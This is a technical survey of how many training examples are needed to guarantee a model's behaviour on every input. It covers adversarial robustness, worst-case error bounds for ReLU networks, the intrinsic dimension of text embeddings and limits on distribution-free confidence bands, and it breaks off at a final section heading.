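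The value of r also depends on how distance is measured. For example, two classes might form concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions. Under ordinary distance, the decision axis is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from both classes. If distance instead means the largest change in any one coordinate, parts of the decision axis are within 0.26 of the inner sphere, measured in ordinary distance. A network that is as robust as possible under one measure may therefore be easy to fool with changes that are small under another.

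### Two sampling conditions

A *nearest-neighbor* classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the training examples form a δ-cover of the data. Let q be a point in the tube and p a data point within ε of it. Some training example lies within δ of p, so that example is within ε + δ of q.

A straight line from p to data of another class has to cross the decision axis, and the crossing point is at least r from both ends. Examples of other classes are therefore at least 2r from p and at least 2r − ε from q. The nearest example has the right label if ε + δ is at most 2r − ε (ignoring ties), which gives

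δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

*Adversarial training* works differently. At each step, it searches around every training example for the change that most confuses the network, and then trains the network to give the changed input the original label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyze an idealized version that succeeds completely, so the network is right everywhere within r of every example. Nothing limits what it does elsewhere. To be safe, q must then lie within r of an example, so ε + δ can be at most r, and the condition is

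δ ≤ r − ε.

With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, nearest-neighbor classification allows a δ of 1, while ball-based training allows a δ of 0.5. Nearest neighbor works with sparser examples because a point far from every example still gets the right label as long as the examples from wrong classes are farther away than the closest one from the right class.

### How a factor of two becomes exponential

Both conditions are sufficient for every shape, but some shapes need fewer examples. To show that the methods really do differ, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a case where they could work out exactly what each requires. The data form two flat, parallel, k-dimensional squares 2 apart, so r = 1.

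The hardest point q lies at a distance ε straight off the square, and its nearest example is a distance δ to the side. By Pythagoras, they are √(ε² + δ²) apart. Nearest neighbor needs this to be at most 2 − ε, which gives δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε). Ball-based training needs it to be at most 1, which gives δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The first limit is 2/√(1 + ε) times the second. Since the number of examples in a cover grows as 1/δ^k, ball-based training needs

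2^k / (1 + ε)^(k/2)

times as many examples. This is at least 2^(k/2), because ε is less than 1. With k = 20, the ratio is at least 1,024, and at ε = 0.5 it is about 18,000. In a follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, state only that the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2). That is safer, because the rule for the size of a cover is exact only up to a constant factor.

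### Why balls miss most of the tube

The idealized training uses balls of radius r to fill a narrower tube. In practice, developers usually choose one radius, train against changes of up to that size, and hope the network also resists such changes to new inputs. The balls and the tube then have the same radius, and in high codimension the balls fill almost none of the tube.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and the same is true of the tube's cross-section. With codimension 500, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.998ε from the data. At that distance, a ball of radius ε around an example has a cross-section with a radius of only about 0.05ε, so it covers points almost directly above the example but misses those above the gaps between examples.

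When the examples form a grid that just covers a flat two-dimensional square, the formula from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gives the share of the tube inside the balls as no more than about π/d, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space. That limit is 26 percent with codimension 10 and 0.6 percent with codimension 500. For any fixed number of examples, the share tends to zero as the codimension grows. About 200 balls of radius 1 cover a square with sides of 20 at any codimension, but covering the whole tube of radius 1 around it takes at least 32,000 with codimension 500, even if the balls can be centered anywhere.

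Training checks the network's behavior in only a small share of the volume. The network may still behave correctly in the rest, but whether it does depends on its inductive bias.

### The experiment with two planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on an artificial dataset called PLANES. It consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, set 2 apart, in spaces of varying codimension. The training examples form a grid on each square, and the test points are at the centers of the grid's cells, as far as possible from the examples. The flat-data conditions give the widest tube that each method can guarantee.

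| Cover radius δ | Training examples | Nearest neighbor: tube radius | Balls of radius 1: tube radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,682 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 6,498 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With 450 examples, attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded with changes smaller than 1, and even smaller changes were enough at higher codimension. This is expected from the table, because balls of radius 1 give no guarantee off the squares at that spacing. Denser examples helped, particularly in low codimension, but even with 6,498 examples the adversarially trained networks were less robust than nearest neighbor was with 450.

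With 1,682 examples, a network that was right throughout every ball would stay right under any change of up to 0.87, at any codimension. According to the 2019 paper, much denser sampling didn't notably improve results in high codimension, so the trained networks probably weren't right throughout the balls. Adversarial training finds only the errors its search reaches, and in high codimension there are many more directions to search.

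Nearest neighbor made no errors at any tube radius below 1, which is better than the 0.75 in the table. This is probably because the grids on the two squares line up, so each example has a counterpart directly opposite and the nearest-neighbor boundary runs exactly halfway between the squares. Nearest neighbor would probably have done worse with randomly placed examples.

The number of examples depends on k but not on d. A grid that covers a k-dimensional cube with sides of length s to within δ needs about

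(√k · s / (2δ))^k

examples. With k = 2, s = 20 and δ = 1, that is 200 per square, or 225 in the experiment because a grid needs a whole number of points along each side. With ten dimensions and the same side and radius, it is 10^15. Doubling δ, which is the most that nearest neighbor could gain, still leaves about 10^12.

### Tests on handwritten digits

On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbor with a well-known adversarially trained network. An attacker could change each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 1, by up to a set limit. The two methods did about equally well at limits up to 0.3, the limit used to train the network. At 0.5, nearest neighbor still classified 78 percent of the images correctly, while the network got none right.

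That comparison favors nearest neighbor, because the attacks targeted the network. With changes of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier could keep 78 percent accuracy against attacks designed for it. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked nearest neighbor directly, they fooled it, but the same images did not fool the network. Some of those images had begun to look like the digit that nearest neighbor predicted, so their original labels may no longer have been correct.

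### Searching the whole cell instead of a ball

The method in the 2019 paper is meant to give networks the advantage of nearest neighbor. It replaces the ball around each example with the example's *Voronoi cell*, the set of all points closer to that example than to any other. The cells leave no gaps and, when the examples are dense, extend far in the directions that lead off the data. The data determine each cell's size and shape, so nobody has to choose a radius. To save time, the method compares each changed input only with the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes.

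Khoury and Hadfield-Menell averaged accuracy over a range of attack sizes on PLANES. Training with cells scored 0.99 with codimension 10 and 0.92 with codimension 500, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for balls. On MNIST with changes of 0.4, training with cells kept 76.3 percent accuracy, while the older ball-trained network kept 2.6 percent. But the older network had trained only on changes up to 0.3, and retraining the ball-based method at 0.4 closed much of the gap in average accuracy (0.76 against 0.81 for cells). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the methods tied at 0.29.

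These scores come from two simple attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. Even when training uses cells, it only searches for errors and cannot prove that none remain. The sampling theorem for nearest neighbor applies to a network trained this way only if the network is correct throughout every cell.

### How far apart real classes are

All of these conditions are useless if r is tiny. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) object that nobody knows whether real data are so well placed, and that r may be extremely small in high dimensions. They cite how common adversarial examples are and a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. The theorem implies that if a class is spread evenly through a cube with sides of 1 and a classifier assigns it less than half of the cube, more than 99 percent of the class is either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of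 an adversarial example. That distance is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 23 apart.

This is weak evidence about r. An adversarial example shows that the network's boundary is close to the data, but r depends only on how close the classes are to each other. Real images also don't fit the theorem's assumption. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same images at different resolutions and found that the share of the space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The theorem's bound guarantees nothing for classes that are concentrated enough. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, and the study leaves open whether geometry, the data or the networks' design is responsible.

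In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between classes by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value.

| Images | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
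| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In all four collections, r, which is half the distance between classes, exceeds the usual attack size. More images could reduce this distance but never increase it, so these values of r are upper limits for all realistic images.

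The sampling condition can be hard to meet even when r is comfortably large. For CIFAR-10, r is at most 0.106, so nearest neighbor needs a δ of at most 2 × (0.106 − 0.031) = 0.15. Every realistic photograph would need a training photograph that differs from it by no more than 38 of 255 brightness levels in any pixel. Two photographs of different dogs will rarely be that similar, so for images the cover is probably a bigger obstacle than r.

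For text, r can also be too small to be useful. Changing one word can make a harmless prompt dangerous, so if distance is measured in changed words, r is at most half a word and the tube contains no other prompts.

### Robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn

Yang and colleagues proved that whenever there is a gap between the classes, some classifier is right everywhere within some distance r of the data. But that classifier compares an input's distance to each class, and measuring those distances requires knowing all the realistic inputs, not just a sample.

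Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that a robust classifier can be hard to learn from a sample even when a perfectly robust one exists. In their construction, all coordinates but one are randomly +1 or −1, and the right label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign indicates the label. A classifier that reads this coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can set the coordinate to zero with a very small change. A robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of the other coordinates, and the number of combinations doubles with every added coordinate. With too few examples, no method does much better than guessing against the attacker.

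CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left only about 2 percent of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85 percent accuracy. Small changes to an image can wipe out such faint signals, so a robust network can't rely on them. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit could fit the training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. Each doubling of the training data raised the share of test images with a proven guarantee by about five percentage points.

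*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) supports the view that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle. It proves that if a classifier is flexible enough to draw any boundary, making it robust to changes of size ε moves its boundary away from the most accurate one by at most a multiple of √ε, or of ε if the most accurate boundary is regular enough.

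Trained networks are still far from this ideal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Random samples from the set look like noise. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it, including images of dogs and trucks.

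Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This correlation fits the geometry of the tube, where errors lie in the many directions that lead off the data, but it doesn't prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure.

Salvatore and colleagues note that directions off the data can't fully explain adversarial examples, because earlier experiments also found them among realistic inputs. The sampling conditions also allow these errors when the training examples do not cover the realistic inputs closely enough.

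## Counting the examples: the effect of dimension

Every count so far has relied on a limit to how fast behavior changes or how sharply a boundary bends, and developers rarely know either. They might find it easier to assume that some neural network of a known size gives the right answer in every situation. The target rule would then have only as many unknowns as the network has weights, but a similar number of examples would not be enough to determine it. Matching the number of examples to the number of unknowns does work for some other families of functions. For example, 100 values fully determine a polynomial in one variable with 100 coefficients.

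### A lower bound for networks of known size

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, calculated how many examples any learning method would need to recover an unknown network everywhere. The target has d inputs between 0 and 1, and some ReLU network with L layers, up to 3d units per layer and weights no larger than c computes it exactly. (Here L counts layers and is not a Lipschitz constant.) To guarantee an error of at most ε at every input, for every target of this kind, a method needs at least

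m ≥ (Ω/(32dε))^d examples, where Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L − 1)/48.

For ε = 1/1024, this simplifies to 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L − 2)). With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the bound is about 10^160, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A network of this size has 11,116 weights and biases. The bound grows exponentially with both the dimension and the depth. Adding an eighth layer would multiply it by 2 × 10^29.

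### A bump that every example misses

The proof compares a network that outputs zero everywhere with one that outputs zero except on a narrow bump. If no example falls on the bump, the two networks give the same output on every example, and no method can determine which of them is the target.

A small network can build such a bump. In one coordinate, the function ½·ReLU(x − y + w) − ReLU(x − y) is zero up to y − w, rises to w/2 at y, then falls at the same rate and continues below zero. The network computes this for each of the d coordinates, adds the results and subtracts (d − 1)·w/2. The total is positive only if every coordinate is within w of the bump's center, and a final ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. This leaves a bump of height w/2 inside a cube with sides of length 2w.

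Further layers make the bump taller. With 45 units per layer and weights of 2, each layer can sum 45 copies of the bump and double the result, multiplying its height by 90. In the seven-layer example, the height can reach about 12 billion times w. Even a bump with w = 10^(−12) is then about 0.012 high, twelve times the permitted error.

Dividing each side of a ten-dimensional cube into five gives about 9.8 million cells, so a million examples leave at least 8.7 million cells empty. The target could have a bump, pointing up or down, in any empty cell. The examples are the same in both cases, so the method makes the same prediction, which will be wrong by at least the bump's height in one of them.

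Choosing each example based on earlier answers does not help. Suppose the method receives only zeros at the m points it samples. If the bump is anywhere else, the method will receive the same zeros and sample the same points, so it will miss the bump. Random choices don't help either, because if there are enough cells, any set of m examples misses at least half of the possible bumps. Active learning can trace a boundary with relatively few examples once it has found one, but here the earlier answers don't indicate where to look.

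A bump that fits in a single cell of the ten-dimensional cube barely affects the average error, because it occupies only about a ten-millionth of the volume. Berner and colleagues note that the number of examples needed for a low average error grows only polynomially with the dimension d. In 15 dimensions, halving the permitted worst-case error multiplies their lower bound on the number of examples by 2^15, or 32,768, while halving the permitted root-mean-square error multiplies the corresponding bound by only 3.4.

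10^160 is so large mainly because the theorem allows extremely steep targets. The limits on size and weights in the seven-layer example permit a Lipschitz constant of up to about 4 trillion. Berner and colleagues also proved an upper bound by covering the cube with a grid and predicting the value at the center of each cell. The same reasoning led to 4^10 examples in ten dimensions, where the Lipschitz constant was far smaller.

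Tighter limits on the weights therefore reduce the lower bound. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, it falls from 10^160 to about 7 × 10^15. If they add up to at most 1, it falls below one, so it no longer rules out any number of examples at this accuracy. The upper bound is still about 10^54 in that case, so the number of examples needed could be anything up to that figure.

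### Average and worst errors in experiments

Berner and colleagues trained a 22-layer network on 1,000 random samples of the curve log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as much. Joining neighboring samples with straight lines would usually have kept the error between them below 0.02, so the large error came from the training method rather than a shortage of samples.

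In the main experiment, "student" networks learned from samples of random five-layer "teacher" networks over 8,640 training runs. The runs used 40 teachers for each of two input dimensions, 1 and 3, and varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000, along with the students' width, batch size and random seed. The worst errors were clearly larger than the average ones, and in one dimension they seemed to stop improving as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the worst error was 0.0027 and the average error was 0.00024. The teacher in that case had spikes between the samples, much like the bumps in the proof. One and three dimensions are too few to test the exponential growth, so these runs support only the gap between average and worst error.

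Berner and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of the theorem. It shows that every method fails on some target in the family, but not that methods fail on typical targets. It also assumes that the developer knows nothing about the target except the size of the network and the limits on its weights. If the developer knew that a simple polynomial came close to the target everywhere, far fewer examples might be enough. The theorem covers only ReLU networks, and Berner and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

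### Later results for other networks

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, studied targets for which a network's approximation error can fall as quickly as one likes as the network grows. Even for these targets, with m training examples in d dimensions, the guaranteed worst error can shrink no faster than about m^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2^d times as many examples. They extended the result to neural operators, which are networks whose input is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point on a map. For neural operators, no method can guarantee that the worst error shrinks as fast as a fixed power of m, however small the power.

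The problem remains for ReLU networks even when the target is very smooth. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed a smooth target, evenly spread inputs and bounded label noise, and excluded networks with extreme slopes. They proved that the worst error of the best-fitting ReLU network can still shrink no faster than n^(−1/(d + 1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving the worst error takes at least 65,536 times as many examples. The average error of the same networks can fall as fast as any method allows.

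Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as SiLU and GELU, have largely replaced it in modern networks, and they can require fewer examples. A tall, narrow bump has to bend sharply, so limits on a function's higher derivatives keep its narrow bumps low. For example, if the fifth derivative is at most 1, a bump 0.1 wide can be at most about 0.00001 high. Ding and colleagues proved that smooth networks can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples if the target is a chain of smooth functions that each take only a few inputs.

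That result is far from practical use. It assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that the network's derivatives of every order stay within set limits. It also requires at least D^4·W^6 examples for a network of depth D and width W. Even a network of depth 4 and width 32 would need about 275 billion examples.

None of these results is a lower bound for transformers. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) notes that most of its arguments about ReLU networks extend to other activation functions that can form bumps, and that its upper bounds carry over to transformers with ReLU units, but an upper bound cannot show that transformers need exponentially many examples. The bump argument probably does apply to transformers with continuous inputs, because it only requires a family of functions that includes a narrow bump at every location, and a transformer's feed-forward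 layers can build one. For text, the counterpart of a bump would be a transformer that behaves well on every prompt except one.

### A bound that grows slowly with dimension

A common reply is that realistic inputs have a low intrinsic dimension, so counting coordinates overstates the problem. Thompson (2025), in *How Much Data Is Enough?*, applies this idea to vision-language models that diagnose diseases from medical images. Such a model converts the image and a written description of each disease into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, then scores each disease by how well its embedding matches the image's. A small change to the description changes the scores only slightly, so the scores have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the description.

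Thompson covers the space of possible descriptions with small balls, bounds the sampling error at the center of each ball, and uses the Lipschitz constant to extend the bound to the rest. The number of labeled images has to be at least

C·(N·k·ln(L/ε) + ln(1/η))/ε².

Here N is the number of diseases, k is the intrinsic dimension of the descriptions, L is the Lipschitz constant, ε is the permitted error, η is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant that Thompson does not specify. With N = 10, k = 20, L = 10, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 425,000·C images. With k = 768, a common number of coordinates for an embedding, and the other values unchanged, it gives about 16 million·C.

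The dimension multiplies the number of images instead of appearing in an exponent because one image can test every possible set of descriptions at once, while a training example in a cover of the inputs gives information only about the inputs near it.

Thompson's bound is uniform over descriptions, but it averages over images. It guarantees that the measured error rate is close to the true one whichever descriptions the doctors choose, but the model could still be badly wrong about a rare kind of image. Thompson argues that the bound supports training on the 100,000 to 200,000 images that medical researchers often have, but we can't confirm that from the formula without a value for C. The images also have to be independent draws from the distribution the model will face, and the descriptions must have a low intrinsic dimension.

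### Measuring the dimension of text

The number of examples needed to guarantee behavior on every input still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. With 20 dimensions, halving the spacing between examples takes about a million times as many examples, so a developer needs to know the dimension fairly accurately.

Published estimates of dimension for text are low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds dimensions of 5 to 38 inside models whose internal states have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Even if these estimates are right, they don't show whether a cover is practical, because at four examples per direction, 5 dimensions require 1,024 examples and 38 require about 8 × 10^22.

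*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated the dimension around single texts. It took medical texts from PubMed, had small language models generate variations of them, and turned each variation into an embedding with 768 coordinates. The estimated dimension was between 4 and 32 for variations from Llama 3.2 1B and between 10 and 21 for Mistral 7B. The estimate rose with the sampling temperature, so it partly reflects how freely the model rewrites. An attacker looking for an unusual phrasing may vary the text in directions that are rare among a small model's variations.

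The result also depends on which embedding model turns the text into numbers. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) used three such models and warns that others may give different results.

Common estimators of intrinsic dimension compare the distances from a point to its nearest neighbors. On a line, the second-nearest neighbor is typically twice as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5 percent farther. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that such estimates are too low in high dimensions, and that the error grows rapidly with the true dimension. If the cover needs four examples per direction, an estimate that is five dimensions too low understates the number of examples needed by a factor of about a thousand.

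Schulte and Rügamer also found a contradiction in how the estimates change inside networks. Almost all networks consist of layers with finite Lipschitz constants, and such a layer cannot raise the dimension of its input, just as stretching a line cannot turn it into a surface. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of many networks. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in six language models, with a peak in the middle layers. Since the true dimension cannot rise, the estimates must reflect something else, which Schulte and Rügamer suggest is how evenly the data spread over the available directions.

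Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of text is zero. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words drawn from a finite vocabulary. Schulte and Rügamer point out that prompts of limited length therefore form a set of isolated points. These points can still be hard to cover. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, and if the spacing has to be finer than the distance between neighboring prompts, each one needs its own label. The number of examples needed depends on the covering number at the required spacing, and the dimension alone can be a misleading guide to that number.

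### Tokens off the smooth surface

Many theorems about low-dimensional data also rely on the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that the data lie on or near a smooth surface with few dimensions. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on the token embeddings of four open language models. For each token, they counted how many others lie within distance r of it. On a smooth surface with k dimensions, this number grows as r^k, so sudden changes in the growth rate are evidence against the hypothesis.

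| Model | Coordinates | Median dimension at small distances | Median dimension at larger distances | Tokens failing the manifold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 389 | 14 | 68 of 50,257 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 of 32,016 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 48 | 6 | 40 of 32,016 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 108 | 5 | 54 of 50,254 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test. At the threshold used, a p-value of 0.001, chance alone would produce 32 to 50 failures per model without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest, which are below one in a million, are hard to attribute to chance. A failure can mean that the surface has a sharp point or a pinch, or that it is smooth but bends very tightly.

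The difference between the two dimension columns matters more for a cover. At a coarse scale, the tokens typically appear to vary in 5 to 14 directions, but at a fine scale they vary in 48 to 4,096, depending on the model. A developer who estimates the dimension at a coarse scale but needs a fine spacing could greatly underestimate the number of examples needed. Single tokens are easy to cover, because labeling the whole vocabulary is enough, but each additional token in a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary.

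Theorems that require a positive reach, including those on reconstructing a shape from balls, also do not apply when the surface has sharp points or pinches. The argument from margins and Lipschitz constants does not need a smooth surface, so it still holds if the developer can count the balls in the cover some other way.

Robinson and colleagues predict that models will respond less consistently to prompts containing the irregular tokens, but they left experiments on the responses to future work. Some of these tokens are linked to words with several meanings. For example, adding an "l" to "aunder" makes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. Robinson and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the irregularities persist in the output of *generic* transformers, meaning almost all possible ones, though a particular trained model could be an exception.

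### Outside the convex hull

A low intrinsic dimension does not ensure that new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data either. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points on a curve that winds through many dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension was 1. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

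They also tested the embeddings of a network already trained to classify photographs. With 10 of the 512 coordinates, chosen at random, 90 percent of new images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20, the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

Two earlier papers made similar points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a new point almost never lies in the hull when the data have more dimensions than examples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that data with a high intrinsic dimension always require extrapolation, because nearly all of their volume lies close to the boundary.

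One reply is to accept that new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training examples and measure how far outside they are. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classifiers have to extrapolate significantly even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent. That distance is of little use for guaranteeing behavior, though, because the hull itself is a poor basis for a guarantee.

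Another reply is to enlarge the hull. Some planning software searches for the best decision according to a learned model, and it needs a region where the model can be trusted. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues' result as a reason the hull may be too restrictive, and describes an extended version. The larger region may suit a model that is accurate throughout it, but enlarging the hull adds no examples and gives the search more room to find places where the model is wrong.

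A developer can instead test a cover without working out the hull or estimating the dimension, by drawing fresh requests and measuring how far each one is from its nearest training example. If 30,000 independent requests are all within δ, the 3/n rule implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests from the same distribution lie farther away. The test cannot rule out rarer requests outside the cover, and an attacker would look for those.

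## Checking whether the wanted behavior is smooth

The spacing of the training examples depends on an assumed limit on how fast the wanted behavior changes between situations. If the wanted behavior changes faster than that, the examples guarantee nothing, even if they cover the whole situation space. Trainers can use their labels to prove that a proposed limit is too low, but they would have to label every situation to prove that it is high enough.

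### The steepest slope among the examples

Suppose the trainers give exact scores to three requests on the line from 0 to 1: −0.8 at 0.2, −0.2 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.6. The score rises by 0.6 over each gap, so the slope is 2 over the first gap and 6 over the second. The target's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 6, and a developer's assumption that L = 3 would be too low.

The same three labels are consistent with a constant of 20. A target with that constant could climb from −0.8 at 0.2 to 2.5 at 0.365 and fall back to −0.2 at 0.5. In that case, the system should refuse a request between two harmless ones. A label at 0.365 would expose this spike, but narrower spikes would still fit in the remaining gaps. As exact examples fill the space, the steepest observed slope approaches the true constant from below, but the developer can't tell how far below it still is.

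Errors in the labels weaken even the lower bound. If each score may be off by 0.05, the true scores at 0.5 and 0.6 might differ by only 0.5, which lowers the bound from 6 to 5. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that allows for such errors and then takes the smallest constant consistent with the data. Its estimate converges to the true constant, but only as the number of examples goes to infinity.

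Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, constructs a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for data with random errors that follow a bell curve. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent. Keslin notes that an upper bound is impossible unless every point has been sampled, and suggests lowering the confidence level so that the lower bound overshoots the true constant more often. This doesn't produce a guarantee, because the confidence level only limits how often the bound may overshoot and doesn't require it to overshoot at any minimum rate.

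An upper limit on the slope has to come from another assumption. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) mentions limits on higher derivatives, which engineers sometimes know from physics, such as from a motor's maximum torque. If the target's second derivative is at most M, the slope inside a gap of width h exceeds the gap's average slope by at most Mh/2. With M = 30, the slope between 0.2 and 0.6 is at most 7.5. But the labels can't confirm M either. They show only that M is at least 20, because the slope has to increase that quickly between the two gaps.

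Ethics and law have no known equivalent of a maximum torque, so a developer has to choose L partly by judgment and then check how much the result depends on it. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) describes such a check for functions with a separate constant for each input. The check identifies the constants that most affect the conclusion, so researchers can study those first.

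### Confidence in one direction only

Statisticians have found the same asymmetry in many other measures of complexity. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) considers the number of peaks in an unknown probability distribution. A sample can show with 95 percent confidence that the distribution has at least three peaks, but without further assumptions no sample can show that it has at most three, because adding a tiny fourth peak would barely change the data. Similarly, labels can show that a rule has at least one exception, but not that it has no others.

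A developer generally cannot rely on the data to determine how smooth the target is and adjust the guarantee accordingly. A *confidence band* is a strip around an estimated curve that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. Genovese and Wasserman proved in *Adaptive Confidence Bands* that, without very restrictive assumptions, the band cannot be made narrow when the true curve is smooth and wide when it is rough. Its width depends on the roughest curve the statistician allows, even if the true curve is flat.

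For curves with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the band's minimum width is roughly proportional to the cube root of L/n, where n is the number of noisy observations. A developer who allows for a constant 1,000 times larger gets a band about ten times as wide, and needs at least 1,000 times as many observations to bring it back to its original width. With no limit on roughness, the width does not shrink as observations are added, even though the band has to hold only at the sampled points. Some estimates adapt to unknown smoothness, so the estimated curve may be very close to the true one, but the statistician can't demonstrate that it is.

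The curves that cause the trouble are close to simple ones except for isolated spikes, like a simple rule with a few narrow exceptions. Hoffmann and Nickl showed in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2011) that adaptive bands become possible if the statistician excludes rough curves too close to smooth ones for the sample to distinguish. They argue that this may be sensible because such curves are vanishingly unlikely if curves are drawn at random in a certain natural way. That argument is weak for laws and moral rules, because people write exceptions into them on purpose.

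Other ways of excluding these functions also depend on assumptions that the data can't supply. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, proved that adaptive bands require functions to be about as rough at large scales as at small ones. A rule that is smooth overall but has a tiny, abrupt exception doesn't meet this condition. The statistician must also choose a constant in the condition in advance, and *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018) shows that this constant affects the band however much data is collected.

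### Guarantees for each individual case

A developer could drop the smoothness assumption and ask for a weaker guarantee, such as a range for each situation that contains the right score with 95 percent probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Existing methods can produce ranges that are right for 95 percent of patients overall without assuming smoothness. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for everyone else.

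Suppose a method makes no assumptions and guarantees, for each individual patient, that its ranges will contain the true outcome 95 percent of the time. Those ranges must then have infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact characteristics never recur, because the data cannot rule out an abrupt change at exactly those characteristics.

Barber and colleagues then tried guaranteeing 95 percent only within every group that makes up at least a minimum share of the population. If that minimum is 1 in 1,000, a method that is right 99.995 percent of the time overall meets the guarantee, because even if all its errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this, and the resulting ranges are usually too wide to be useful. The guarantee is easier to meet if it covers only certain groups, such as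 all patients within some distance of a given patient, but then it depends on how the developer measures distance.

Yes-or-no labels cause a further problem when graders disagree. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied ranges for the probability that a request gets a "yes". If graders are evenly split on every request, a range that is valid for all possible rules at 95 percent confidence must have an average length of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many labels are collected. The theorem assumes that the probability of any exact request recurring is zero, which is nearly true of long prompts.

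More recent work has not removed these limits. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the impossibility results and describes relaxations, including one that gives approximate guarantees under an additional assumption about how prediction errors are distributed.

### What a smoothness test certifies

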